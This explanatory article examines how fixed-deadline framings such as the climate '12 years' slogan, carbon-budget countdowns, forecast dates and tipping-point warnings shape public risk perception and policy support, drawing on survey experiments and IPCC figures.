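# How fixed deadline framings affect public and policy responses to technological risk

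## What a deadline claim says and how a range becomes one date

Deadline framing means presenting a risk with a fixed date or a stated amount of time remaining. Scientists, governments, campaigners and journalists have used it for nuclear war, climate change, epidemics and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A date replaces a quantity that few people can picture, such as a temperature or a probability, with one that everyone uses daily. It also leaves out information, because the evidence behind a public deadline is usually a range of dates with conditions attached. How much is lost depends on the kind of claim and on where in the range the chosen date falls.

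### Kinds of deadline

Four well-known examples show how much these claims differ. *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018), a Guardian news story published on 8 October 2018, reported a warning from climate scientists that only a dozen years remained in which to keep global warming to 1.5°C. The Doomsday Clock, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists since 1947, has its hands set shortly before midnight, which represents global catastrophe. In March 2020 the White House issued guidelines titled "15 Days to Slow the Spread", which asked Americans to stay at home where possible and avoid gatherings. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems overtake human experts by the end of 2027.

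An event deadline is a claim that something will happen by a date. A reader who takes *AI 2027* as a forecast takes it as an event deadline, and can check on the date whether the event has happened. An action deadline is a claim that people must act by a date or lose the chance to prevent harm, as in the Guardian headline. Action deadlines are much harder to check, since nobody can observe on the day whether the chance has gone.

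The Doomsday Clock makes neither claim. A committee sets the clock's distance to midnight to show how great it judges the danger to be. The minutes do not correspond to any length of calendar time, and the committee can move the hands back.

The White House slogan was a call for action over a fixed period, starting at once. Listeners could also take it as an event deadline and expect the restrictions to end on the sixteenth day, although it contained no such promise.

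A deadline slogan can be read as two different claims. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist, was a lead author of the scientific report behind the "12 years" headline. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, written for young climate protesters, Allen (2019) noted that slogan writers were vague about whether climate chaos would arrive after 12 years or people had 12 years to avert it. He considered both versions misleading, for different reasons.

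The wording of a deadline also matters. A date frame gives the calendar year ("by 2030"), and a time-left frame gives the interval ("in 12 years"). The two are equivalent only on the day the interval is calculated. Each time a speaker repeats the interval without subtracting the time that has passed, the deadline moves later. For example, Scientific American quoted two candidates at a Democratic presidential debate in the United States in July 2019. Pete Buttigieg said that "we have 12 years" before the horizon of catastrophe, and Beto O'Rourke said that no more than 10 remained. Both appealed to science. Counted from the day of the debate, Buttigieg's figure ends in 2031 and O'Rourke's in 2029.

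### What researchers measure, and how

Research on deadline framing deals with several outcomes, and a message can push them in different directions.

- **Perceived risk** is how likely and how serious people judge a threat to be. Researchers usually ask for ratings on a numbered scale.
- **Response efficacy** is the belief that an action would reduce the threat. Its opposite extreme is fatalism, the belief that the outcome is settled whatever anyone does.
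- **Policy support** is approval of a specific measure, such as a tax or a ban, or of giving the issue priority in government.
- **Behaviour** covers what people do, for example donating, voting or staying at home. Many studies record only what people say they intend to do, which is a weaker measure.
- **Trust** is the belief that the source of a warning is competent and honest. It matters most for the next warning from the same source.

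These outcomes need to be measured separately because improving one may not improve another. Hearing that a disaster is three years away may lead someone both to judge the risk to be higher and to conclude that no policy could work in time. Measuring only perceived risk would make that message look like a success.

Most of the direct evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit participants, often from an online panel, and randomly assign them to read different versions of a message. One group might read a news article with a 12-year deadline and another the same article without it. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is an effect of the wording.

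Suppose that, in a hypothetical experiment, 500 people in each group rate their policy support from 1 to 7. The deadline group averages 5.4 and the comparison group 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. The estimated effect is 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.39. The deadline probably raised support, but the increase could be trivial or large enough to matter. A smaller sample would probably not have detected the effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence that a deadline does nothing.

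Participants in a survey experiment are paid to read a message once and answer within minutes. Outside the study, people encounter a deadline many times, from sources they have chosen, alongside rebuttals and jokes. A survey experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an effect lasts or what legislators do. It also cannot test what happens when the date passes, unless the researchers wait for years or invent a fictional deadline.

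Historical cases provide some evidence on this, but they lack a comparison group. In October 2018, for example, newspaper coverage of climate change reached its highest level of the year. MeCCO's *2018 Year End Retrospective* (2018), from a media observatory then tracking 62 newspaper sources around the world, attributed the peak mainly to the scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. There is no comparable month in which the same report appeared without the "12 years" headlines, so the share of attention due to the deadline itself remains unknown.

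### How 2030–2052 became "12 years"

The 1992 United Nations climate convention committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining "dangerous" numerically. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how a numerical limit emerged. From the mid-1990s, scientists and governments increasingly settled on a temperature limit of 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and the 2015 Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a more ambitious alternative. In the years before Paris, climate modellers found that peak temperature rises almost in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that humans have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a fixed total of emissions, called the carbon budget. Finally, researchers calculated how many years would pass before the world crossed the limit.

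That figure reached the public through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its October 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Those dates were 12 to 34 years away. In IPCC documents, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. If the remaining third is split evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of crossing 1.5°C before 2030 was about one in six.

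The range follows from two uncertain numbers. Allen and colleagues estimated that human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.0°C (likely range 0.8 to 1.2°C) and was adding 0.2°C per decade (likely range 0.1 to 0.3°C). At the central values, the remaining 0.5°C of warming before 1.5°C would take 25 years, until the early 2040s. Allen used a rate slightly above 0.2°C and put the best estimate at around 2040. To get 2030, he had to combine two less favourable values that were still within the range of uncertainty, 1.2°C of warming so far and 0.25°C per decade. The remaining 0.3°C then takes 12 years.

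Carbon Brief's *The IPCC’s special report on climate change at 1.5C* explained at the time that the IPCC's date refers to when long-term warming caused by humans would cross 1.5°C, with natural ups and downs removed. A single hot year above 1.5°C would therefore not count as the crossing.

The full range was easy for reporters to find, since it is in the opening paragraph of the IPCC's *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers* (2018), the shortest official version of the findings. Many headline writers still used only the near end. Besides the Guardian's 12 years, ThinkProgress cited a Washington Post headline that gave the world "just over a decade" to get climate change under control, and Carbon Brief's press summary included "barely 10 years". The IPCC itself had drawn attention to 2030. On the day of publication, its Twitter account quoted a co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte,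 as saying that what happened between then and 2030 was critical, according to *Global Warming Report, an ‘Ear-Splitting Wake-Up Call’ Warns UN Chief*, a news report carried by TRANSCEND Media Service.

Her remark points to a different source for the year 2030. Allen and colleagues examined modelled pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In these, global CO2 emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. This 2030 date is an emissions milestone and does not come from the temperature range. ThinkProgress defended O'Rourke's version of the claim on this ground. It quoted Andrew Jones of Climate Interactive, a think tank that models climate policy, as saying that O'Rourke had interpreted the findings correctly.

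A third calculation starts from the carbon budget. The World Resources Institute commentary *World Is on Track to Exceed its “Carbon Budget” in 12 Years* used the budget that gives a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C and concluded that constant emissions would exhaust it in 2030.

So 2030 was the early end of a temperature range, a point on the way to net zero and, by one estimate, the year a carbon budget would run out. This coincidence probably made "12 years" look better supported than any one of these calculations would have. It also helps explain why the dispute over the slogan lasted so long, since each side could cite a passage from the same document. For anyone committed to the 1.5°C limit, "emissions must fall by nearly half within 12 years" is a fair paraphrase of the modelled pathways, but none of the three calculations supports "catastrophe begins in 12 years".

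Scientists objected most to the second version. James Skea, a co-chair of the report, said that the panel "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world". The Illinois Answers Project followed up with him about this statement after Sean Casten, a member of the US Congress from Illinois, suggested a hard deadline. In Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), the palaeoclimate researcher Andrea Dutton said that the media had "latched onto" the figure and mischaracterised the findings. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe worried that 12 years can seem like a long time and might encourage people to relax at first. A Scientific American column, however, complained that repeated fact-checks of politicians who cited the warning disrupted the discussion more than they helped the public understand the issue.

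The scientific case against a sudden jump in risk at 1.5°C is strong, with one qualification. Allen and colleagues described risks that grow with each increment of warming and are higher at 1.5°C than in 2018, and higher still at 2°C. They also judged, with medium confidence, that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could become unstable at around 1.5 to 2°C of warming, raising sea level by several metres over hundreds to thousands of years. That is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly or irreversibly, but nobody could tie it to the year 2030.

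Warming has since run ahead of the 2018 central estimate. In June 2026 Health Policy Watch reported on an annual scientific update which found that human-caused warming was rising by 0.27°C per decade and projected that it would pass 1.5°C around 2030. Euronews (2026) reported the same year from the same findings. The near end of the range is now the central expectation, and 2030 may be quite accurate as an event deadline for 1.5°C. This does not support the cliff-edge reading. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), a regular assessment of government policies, warned that the coming breach cannot be an excuse for defeatism, since every further increment of warming brings more damage.

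### The arithmetic of a carbon clock

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that humans can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. Scientists state it in gigatonnes (Gt), or billions of tonnes, and always with a probability. A budget becomes a countdown by simple division:

time left = remaining budget / annual emissions

Allen and colleagues estimated that the world could emit another 580 Gt of CO2 from the start of 2018 and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming. At the 42 Gt a year the world was then emitting, that budget would last 13.8 years, until late 2031.

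This result assumes that emissions stay at 42 Gt until the last day and then stop. If they fall in a straight line to zero, average emissions over the period are half the starting level, and the same budget lasts twice as long:

time to zero = 2 × remaining budget / annual emissions

That comes to 27.6 years. The IPCC's chapter on emission pathways gives much the same result, with net zero in about 30 years for a budget of 580 Gt and 20 years for 420 Gt. "14 years left" and "28 years to reach zero" therefore describe the same budget.

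The choice of budget matters as much as the assumption about emissions. The 2018 assessment contained four budgets for 1.5°C, one for each combination of two probabilities and two ways of measuring global temperature. One method uses air temperature near the surface everywhere, while the other combines air temperature over land with water temperature at sea.

| Temperature measure | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget from start of 2018 | Years left at a constant 42 Gt | Years to zero in a straight line |
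|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air everywhere | 50% | 580 Gt | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Air everywhere | 66% | 420 Gt | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Air and sea surface | 50% | 770 Gt | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| Air and sea surface | 66% | 570 Gt | 13.6 | 27.1 |

If emissions stay constant, the deadline could fall anywhere from the end of 2027 to the spring of 2036. None of the four rows gives a date in 2030. WRI's figure uses the budget in the last row, which would run out in the middle of 2031 at 42 Gt a year. It would run out in 2030 only if annual emissions were about 45 Gt, the top of the IPCC's range for current emissions.

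Uncertainty about the budget itself is even larger. Allen and colleagues put the uncertainty in the climate's response to emissions at ±400 Gt. For a budget of 580 Gt, this alone means the time left at constant emissions could be anywhere from about 4 to about 23 years. They listed a further ±250 Gt for the amount of warming so far, and another ±250 Gt depending on what happens to other greenhouse gases.

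The same arithmetic shows why it is a mistake to treat an action deadline as a grace period. If emissions stay at 42 Gt a year for 12 years and governments act only then, this will use 504 Gt of the 580 Gt budget. The remaining 76 Gt allows a straight-line fall to zero over 3.6 years. Each year of waiting takes two years off the time available for the decline. Allen said that needing to halve emissions by 2030 "doesn't mean we have 12 years to act", because the cuts have to begin immediately.

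Some institutions display the result of this division as a public countdown. Asayama and colleagues named two, Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute on Global Commons and Climate Change in Germany, whose websites have shown the time remaining for 1.5°C and 2°C. Unlike the Doomsday Clock, these clocks rest on a calculation that anyone can repeat. Cutting emissions slows the countdown, reaching net zero would stop it, and removing CO2 from the air on a large scale would reverse it. But a display that counts in seconds suggests too much precision, because the budget estimate is uncertain by many years.

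The latest published budget is much smaller than the 2018 one. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the November 2026 edition of an annual accounting by researchers from more than 90 institutions, put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 Gt and projected emissions of 43.3 Gt for the year. At that rate, the budget would last about 3.5 years, or about 7 years if emissions fell in a straight line to zero. The annual emissions figure is also an estimate. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the increase from 42.8 Gt in 2025 comes entirely from land use, such as deforestation and peat fires, which researchers find harder to measure than the burning of fossil fuels.

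Research teams still disagree by about a year's worth of emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimated 170 Gt remaining at the start of 2026, or roughly four years of emissions. The Indicators of Global Climate Change, an annual update by another large group of scientists, estimated 130 Gt for the same date, which its summary gave as around three years. Subtracting eight years of emissions at 42 Gt a year from the 2018 figure of 580 Gt would leave 244 Gt. The comparison is rough because methods have changed, but it suggests that revised estimates have shortened the countdown by two or three years, in addition to the eight that passed.

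Revisions can also keep the remaining carbon budget from shrinking while emissions continue. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a website that presents the IGCC data, explained that the estimate of 130 Gt had not changed from the year before, although the world had since emitted about 42 Gt. Scientists had found a smaller increase in human-caused warming than they expected, and this largely offset the year's emissions. The website's budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C is 30 Gt, which runs out in 2026, while the budget for a 50% chance runs out in 2029.

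### The most likely year and the median date

Technology forecasters often prefer to express uncertainty about a date as a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each year, rather than as a range. Reducing the distribution to one date also requires a choice, and two common choices can be years apart. The modal year is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, according to the forecast.

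Take an invented forecast for some technological event, made at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The modal year is 2027, since no other single year has a higher chance. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A headline writer could correctly call this "a forecast for 2027" or "a forecast for 2030". There is no average date, because there is some chance that the event never happens.

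Readers who treat the modal year as a prediction will probably be disappointed. The forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027. If it doesn't, that is very weak evidence against the forecast, just as a dry day is very weak evidence against a 20% chance of rain. To the public, though, 2027 will look like a missed deadline.

The dates also move when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that 2027 ends without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else. The probabilities of the remaining possibilities must now add up to 100%, so each is divided by 0.8. The chance for 2028 rises from 15% to about 19%, for 2029 from 12% to 15%, and for 2030 from 10% to 12.5%. Together they make about 46%, so the median is now later than 2030. The modal year is now 2028. If 2028 and 2029 also pass without the event, the modal year moves first to 2029 and then to 2030, provided that no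 single later year started with a chance above 10%. A forecaster who published only the modal year would therefore announce "next year" every December without having changed the original forecast.

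## What countdown wording does to attention and support

Researchers have studied countdowns mostly in warnings about climate change and other environmental threats. One experiment compared the "12 years" message with no message, and a later series compared two wordings of the same deadline, one giving the date and the other the time left. Both found that countdowns made a threat seem more serious or closer, and both found some increase in support. Neither design shows how much adding a deadline to a warning changes its effect.

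### The "12 years" article

In 2021 Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse published an experiment in which they randomly assigned more than 1,000 American participants from an online panel to three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change. Another read an article that mentioned the deadline but rejected it because action at any time makes a difference. The control group read nothing.

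According to the University of Central Florida's summary of the results, *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, readers of the deadline article judged climate change to be more severe than the control group did and gave more support to political action on it. They were also more confident that they could do something about it, individually and collectively. Readers of the refutation were more confident too, but they did not support political action significantly more than the control group did.

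Critics of the slogan had predicted despair and disengagement. Kohl found no evidence of either, and thought the results better fit the view that climate change engages people more when it seems close.

The control group makes this result hard to interpret. People who have just read about climate change may rate it as more important because it is on their minds, whatever the article said. The results for response efficacy suggest a similar effect. Both articles raised response efficacy even though they made opposite claims about the deadline, so the most likely cause is something they shared.

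This design could miss harm caused by a deadline. If reading any climate article raised response efficacy and a deadline halved that gain, readers of the deadline article would still score higher than people who had read nothing. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that the "12 years" article leaves people feeling more helpless than before, but it cannot rule out that the same article would have raised response efficacy more without the deadline. Research on fear appeals, which examines when frightening messages lead to action and when they lead to avoidance, is more directly relevant to that question.

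Only the deadline article raised support significantly above the control group's, but this does not show that it won more support than the refutation. The University of Central Florida did not report a direct comparison of the two articles. In a hypothetical experiment with 333 people in each group, who rate their support from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference between two groups must reach about 0.23 points to be statistically significant. If the deadline article raises support by 0.25 points and the refutation raises it by 0.15, only the deadline article passes the test. The gap between the two articles is 0.10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.33, so the refutation could be as effective as the deadline article, or more effective.

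### A year or a number of years

In *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, Tetik and Faro (2025) examined 24 years of online news articles about climate change and found that 93% used date frames. One reason may be that a calendar year never needs updating.

Earlier research on money suggested that time-left frames make the future feel further away. Tetik and Faro suspected that this holds only for events people look forward to. They asked 201 participants to imagine either receiving or paying $3,500. Participants saw the same delay worded as "in October 2023" and "in 5 months", and chose the wording that made it feel shorter. Of those who imagined receiving money, 58% chose the date, compared with 38% of those who imagined paying. With about 100 people in each group, a 58–42 split within one group could easily be chance, but the 20-point difference between the groups is much less likely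 to be (p = 0.007).

If this reversal is real, the effect of a countdown depends on how the audience feels about the event. "In five years" might feel further off than the equivalent date to people who welcome the event, and closer to people who dread it.

The other online experiments dealt mainly with environmental threats. In three of them, participants read a prediction in one of the two frames and rated how long the time until then felt, from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long).

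| Prediction | Date given | Average with date | Average with time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon rainforest becomes savannah | 2064 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Andean bears face extinction | 2063 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Andean bears keep a healthy population | 2063 | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Andean bears become extinct (donation experiment) | 2062 | 3.25 | 2.70 |

The wording made a difference of 0.3 to 0.55 points when there was a threat, and almost none when there wasn't. In the experiment that described two different futures for the bears, the prospect of extinction shortened the perceived time by 1.9 points, about four times the effect of the wording.

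In another experiment, 150 people compared two versions of a headline about drought. Of these, 53% found "in 7 years" more urgent than "by 2030", 24% found the date more urgent, and 23% saw no difference.

Tetik and Faro then tested the same headline outside a survey. A news app sent its users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of the 23,035 users, 2.5% of those who received the "in 7 years" version clicked on it, compared with 1.9% of those who received the "by 2030" version. If the groups were equal in size, the countdown brought in about 70 extra readers.

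The two percentages imply that time-left wording raised clicks by about 32%. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, a later summary by Faro, puts the increase at 25% among around 20,000 readers. Rounding explains most of the discrepancy, since percentages this small could reflect an increase of anywhere from about 26% to 38%. The lower figure is safer to quote, provided it appears with the absolute increase of roughly half a percentage point, because the relative increase sounds more impressive. About 97 or 98 of every 100 users did not click on the notification in either version.

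The donation experiment came closer to measuring support than clicks do, since a click shows only attention. Its 295 participants read about two endangered species, Andean bears and leatherback sea turtles, and chose which of two charities should receive $100. The researchers promised to donate the money according to one randomly selected participant's choice. When the bears' extinction date appeared as time left, 54% chose the bears' charity, compared with 41% when it appeared as a year.

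The sample was small, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points. Participants were also dividing someone else's money between two good causes and could not keep any of it, so the result shows that a countdown can draw donations from one cause to another, but not that countdowns increase the total that people give. If every charity appeal had a countdown, the sector might gain nothing.

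The 2025 conference paper covered five online experiments and the field test. The fuller version, published in the Journal of Consumer Research as *The Final Countdown*, has eight online experiments. King's Business School's *Is that the time?* (2026) reported the same overall finding from the fuller version, that time-left wording makes environmental threats feel closer and increases engagement and support for action. The effect has been in the same direction for deforestation, drought and extinction, and over intervals from 7 to 41 years, a range that does not include deadlines only one or two years away.

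### Whether closeness is what matters

The usual explanation for these effects is psychological distance, or how near or far an event feels. An event can feel distant because it is far away in time or place, because its victims seem unlike oneself, or because it seems hypothetical. According to this explanation, a countdown makes a threat feel closer, and people do more about threats that feel close.

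There is good evidence that the wording of a time frame can make a risk feel closer. In three studies, Chandran and Menon's *When a Day Means More than a Year* (2004) found that people saw a health hazard as closer and more concrete when they read how often it strikes "every day" rather than "every year". Those who read the "every day" wording also judged their own risk to be higher and were more inclined to take precautions. Tetik and Faro's explanation is more specific to deadlines. According to King's Business School, it is that stating the time left makes people feel that time is counting down. Related studies suggest that the effect extends beyond environmental issues. *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy* (Faro, Tetik and colleagues, 2025) found that living "34 more years" feels shorter than living "until the age of 84".

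Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026) reported in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* that attempts to make climate change seem closer in time or to people's own social group did not consistently reduce psychological distance. Alarming vocabulary may not help either. In a survey of 5,137 Americans described in The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024), terms such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not increase urgency or support for climate policies.

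The largest test of the second step is a study of climate messages in 63 countries. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage from a novel, then measured four outcomes. An exercise meant to reduce psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It also raised policy support among people whose belief in climate change was already modest or high, but had little effect among sceptics. Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult raised overall policy support the most, by 2.6 points.

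The gains may have been this small partly because average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for improvement.

The behavioural results were worse. Participants could have real trees planted by completing up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for particular number combinations. None of the exercises increased the number of pages completed, and the distance exercise appeared to reduce it. Fatigue may be one reason. The median participant spent almost five minutes on the distance exercise and just over one on the control passage, according to Doell, Todorova and colleagues (2024) in *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five exercises appeared to increase tree planting, but the distance exercise was not one of them. They also suggested that vivid consequences might make a single person's trees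 seem futile.

This study is often cited in favour of countdowns, including by Tetik and Faro, but it did not test one. As Doell and colleagues described it, the distance exercise presented recent natural disasters in the participant's own country and asked people to write about climate impacts on their community. It presented climate change as current and nearby, whereas a countdown leaves the harm in the future and stresses how soon it will arrive. The 63-country result supports the general idea that closeness strengthens belief, but it provides little evidence about whether a date is a good way to create that closeness.

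*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, a later study published in 2025, tested several of the same exercises but reported that reducing psychological distance increased people's motivation to exert effort against climate change. The effect on behaviour probably depends on what the task demands and how tired people are when they reach it.

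Researchers also disagree about how much distance matters. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites a review arguing that researchers have overestimated how distant climate change seems to people and how well that distance predicts what they do. Much of the older evidence is correlational, and Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Climate Change From a Distance* that the causation could run the other way. People who do not want to make sacrifices may therefore come to see the problem as more distant.

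A message that creates urgency may still not win support for policies that require personal sacrifice. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, 2021) studied 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. According to the press release, carried by Scimex as *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*, people who saw climate change as urgent tended to support long-term targets for temperature and emissions, but this support did not extend to measures that required personal sacrifice, such as eating less meat or using petrol cars less. Information about a measure's purpose did increase support, even for measures of this kind.

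This affects how much can be concluded from the "12 years" result. Agreeing that the government should prioritize climate change requires no sacrifice from a survey participant, much like endorsing a target for 2050. The effect might have been smaller, or absent, if the question had been about a fuel tax.

### Repetition, memory and trust

None of these experiments followed people through a countdown lasting years. Time-left wording may have an advantage partly because it is rare, since only about 7% of the climate articles used anything other than a date. If editors adopted it everywhere, readers might stop paying attention to it. They might also see that the number was not going down, as happens when speakers repeat an old interval.

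Some evidence suggests that people do not accurately retain deadlines. The IPCC's sixth assessment report said that global emissions had to peak by 2025 for a realistic chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds* described a survey that asked British members of parliament, and the public in Britain and three other countries, for that year. Both groups overestimated the time left, although the statement had received wide publicity. The answer options probably exaggerated the error, because they ran from 2025 to 2050, which made every wrong answer too late. Still, a deadline is unlikely to guide people's decisions if they cannot recall it.

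Expert judgement is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour over time. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country study, behavioural scientists predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as "no intervention will have any effect". A large international experiment on plastic pollution may provide better field evidence on countdowns. The experiment includes wording about how much time is left and involves the campaign group Break Free From Plastic, according to London Business School's *How LBS sustainability research influences business practice and policy*.

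The largest gap in this evidence is the effect on trust. The deadline experiments measured perceived threat, response efficacy, policy support, perceived time, clicks and donations. The 63-country study did measure trust in climate scientists, but only in the control group, so it cannot show whether any message changed it. Every environmental deadline in these experiments was also still in the future when participants read about it, and the earliest was 2030.

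## How tipping points affect concern and cooperation

Like an action deadline, a warning about a climate tipping point implies that people must act before a limit is reached, but the limit is a threshold of warming rather than a date. Climate scientists adopted the term in the mid-2000s partly because they hoped it would create urgency, but experiments on individual readers have found little sign that it does. Experiments in which groups play for money have found that a threshold can greatly improve cooperation, provided the players know almost exactly where it is.

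### Effects on individual readers

In the summer of 2020, researchers in Germany tested whether people find climate change more alarming when they expect it to be abrupt. They randomly assigned 381 online participants to four groups. One group read that the climate would change steadily if emissions stayed the same, and watched a straight line extend across a graph of temperature. Another read that the climate would change abruptly after passing tipping points, and watched a curve that grew steeper. A third group read only basic facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

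Readers of the tipping-point message understood it, rating the likelihood of abrupt changes at 5.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.8 among those who read about steady change. But all four groups gave climate change about the same overall risk rating. Bellamy (2023), summarising the experiment in a study of British opinion, noted that the abrupt version did not make climate change seem less controllable or more catastrophic. It also did not reduce response efficacy, the belief that acting on climate change would work.

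Participants could also pledge part of a €50 voucher they might win in a lottery. Those who had seen either forecast pledged about €7 more on average than those who had read nothing, and the two forecast groups did not differ significantly from each other. The €7 difference was only just statistically significant. As in the "12 years" experiment, simply reading about climate change may have prompted the larger pledges. The group that read only the basic facts did not differ significantly from any of the others.

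The participants were already worried about climate change, which left little room for a stronger reaction. The message also gave no estimate of when any tipping point would be passed, so the experiment tested responses to the idea of abrupt change, but not to a deadline for preventing it.

A larger experiment in Norway did find an effect, though a very small one. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, surveyed 851 adults in late 2022. Half read a two- to three-minute text about tipping points, and the others read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Everyone rated their concern before and after reading. Concern rose significantly among those who read about tipping points, but not among those who read the general text.

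Nadeau and colleagues estimated that the tipping-point text raised concern by 0.14 standard deviations more than the general text did (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.27). An alternative calculation gave 0.08. If 0.14 is right, the average reader of the tipping-point text was more concerned than about 56% of those who read the general text, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Most of the change came from people who moved from agreeing that they were concerned to agreeing completely, so the text mainly reinforced existing concern.

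The results of the two experiments are compatible because the German one, with about 95 people in each group, could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly three times the Norwegian effect.

Unfamiliarity with tipping points may explain part of the weak response. Before the experiment, Nadeau and colleagues asked the Norwegian participants how well they knew the concept, and asked those who claimed some familiarity for an example. Only 13% could name a correct example or describe a correct feature. Recalling an example is harder than recognising one, but even in Bellamy's British survey, which listed ten tipping points, about a quarter of respondents had heard of none. A short text may not be enough to teach people an unfamiliar idea and also change how they judge a risk.

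The answers also suggest which part of the idea people remember. Of the 153 Norwegians who offered an example or description, 46 mentioned that the change would be hard to reverse, and only eight mentioned that it would not be gradual. Nadeau and colleagues suggested that permanent loss may worry people more than sudden change. If so, the German experiment varied the less worrying feature, suddenness.

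More vivid material has had mixed results. Bellamy described a study of 404 people who went to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which the Atlantic Ocean's circulation shuts down and the climate changes within days. They became more concerned about climate change, but judged abrupt changes to be less likely and further away. The film may have made such changes look like fiction. Nadeau and colleagues reported on a negotiation game about tipping points played by scientists and campaigners. The players were highly concerned from the start, and their ratings of the risk did not change significantly, although their comments suggested greater concern.

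### The dispute over the term

Some researchers want to stop using "tipping points" as a general label. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argued in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the label covers processes with too little in common. Ice sheet loss is self-reinforcing and irreversible, but not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point scientists proposed, but its area appears to shrink in proportion to warming and could recover. Researchers have since applied the term to migration, electric cars and food waste.

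The word "point" also suggests a precision that the science lacks. A major review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. There may not be a single threshold. Kopp and colleagues noted that in some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run but not in another with identical emissions.

Kopp and colleagues object to using "tipping point" as a call to action because governments often act after a visible crisis, and crossing a tipping point may not be visible at the time. New York City, for example, invested heavily in climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. But Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever be able to announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. Kopp and colleagues also cited Bellamy's finding that the British public had more doubts about society's ability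 to respond effectively to tipping points than to climate change in general.

They were most concerned that people confuse tipping points with political targets. The 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement is a negotiated benchmark, but "the 1.5°C tipping point" has become a common phrase in news reports and even in scientific papers. People who expect sudden change at 1.5°C might support risky emergency measures to stay just below it, or give up once the world has crossed it. If they see no such change, they might also trust scientists' next warning less.

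Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter who helped establish the concept, rejected the criticism in an email to Grist. He said that the paper misrepresented efforts to clarify the term and could mislead readers into thinking that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the framing helps people understand the risks. He has continued to use it, leading the Global Systems Institute's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025). In *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet* (Lenton, 2025), he argued that societies can reach tipping points too, citing the rapid uptake of solar power and electric vehicles.

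This dispute is partly about physics and partly about communication. Kopp and colleagues did not deny that ice sheets or ocean currents could change irreversibly. They recommended studying these changes under more specific names and using phrases such as "potential surprises" with the public. Whether the term "tipping point" does harm is a separate question, and they presented their claims about fear and paralysis as hypotheses to be tested.

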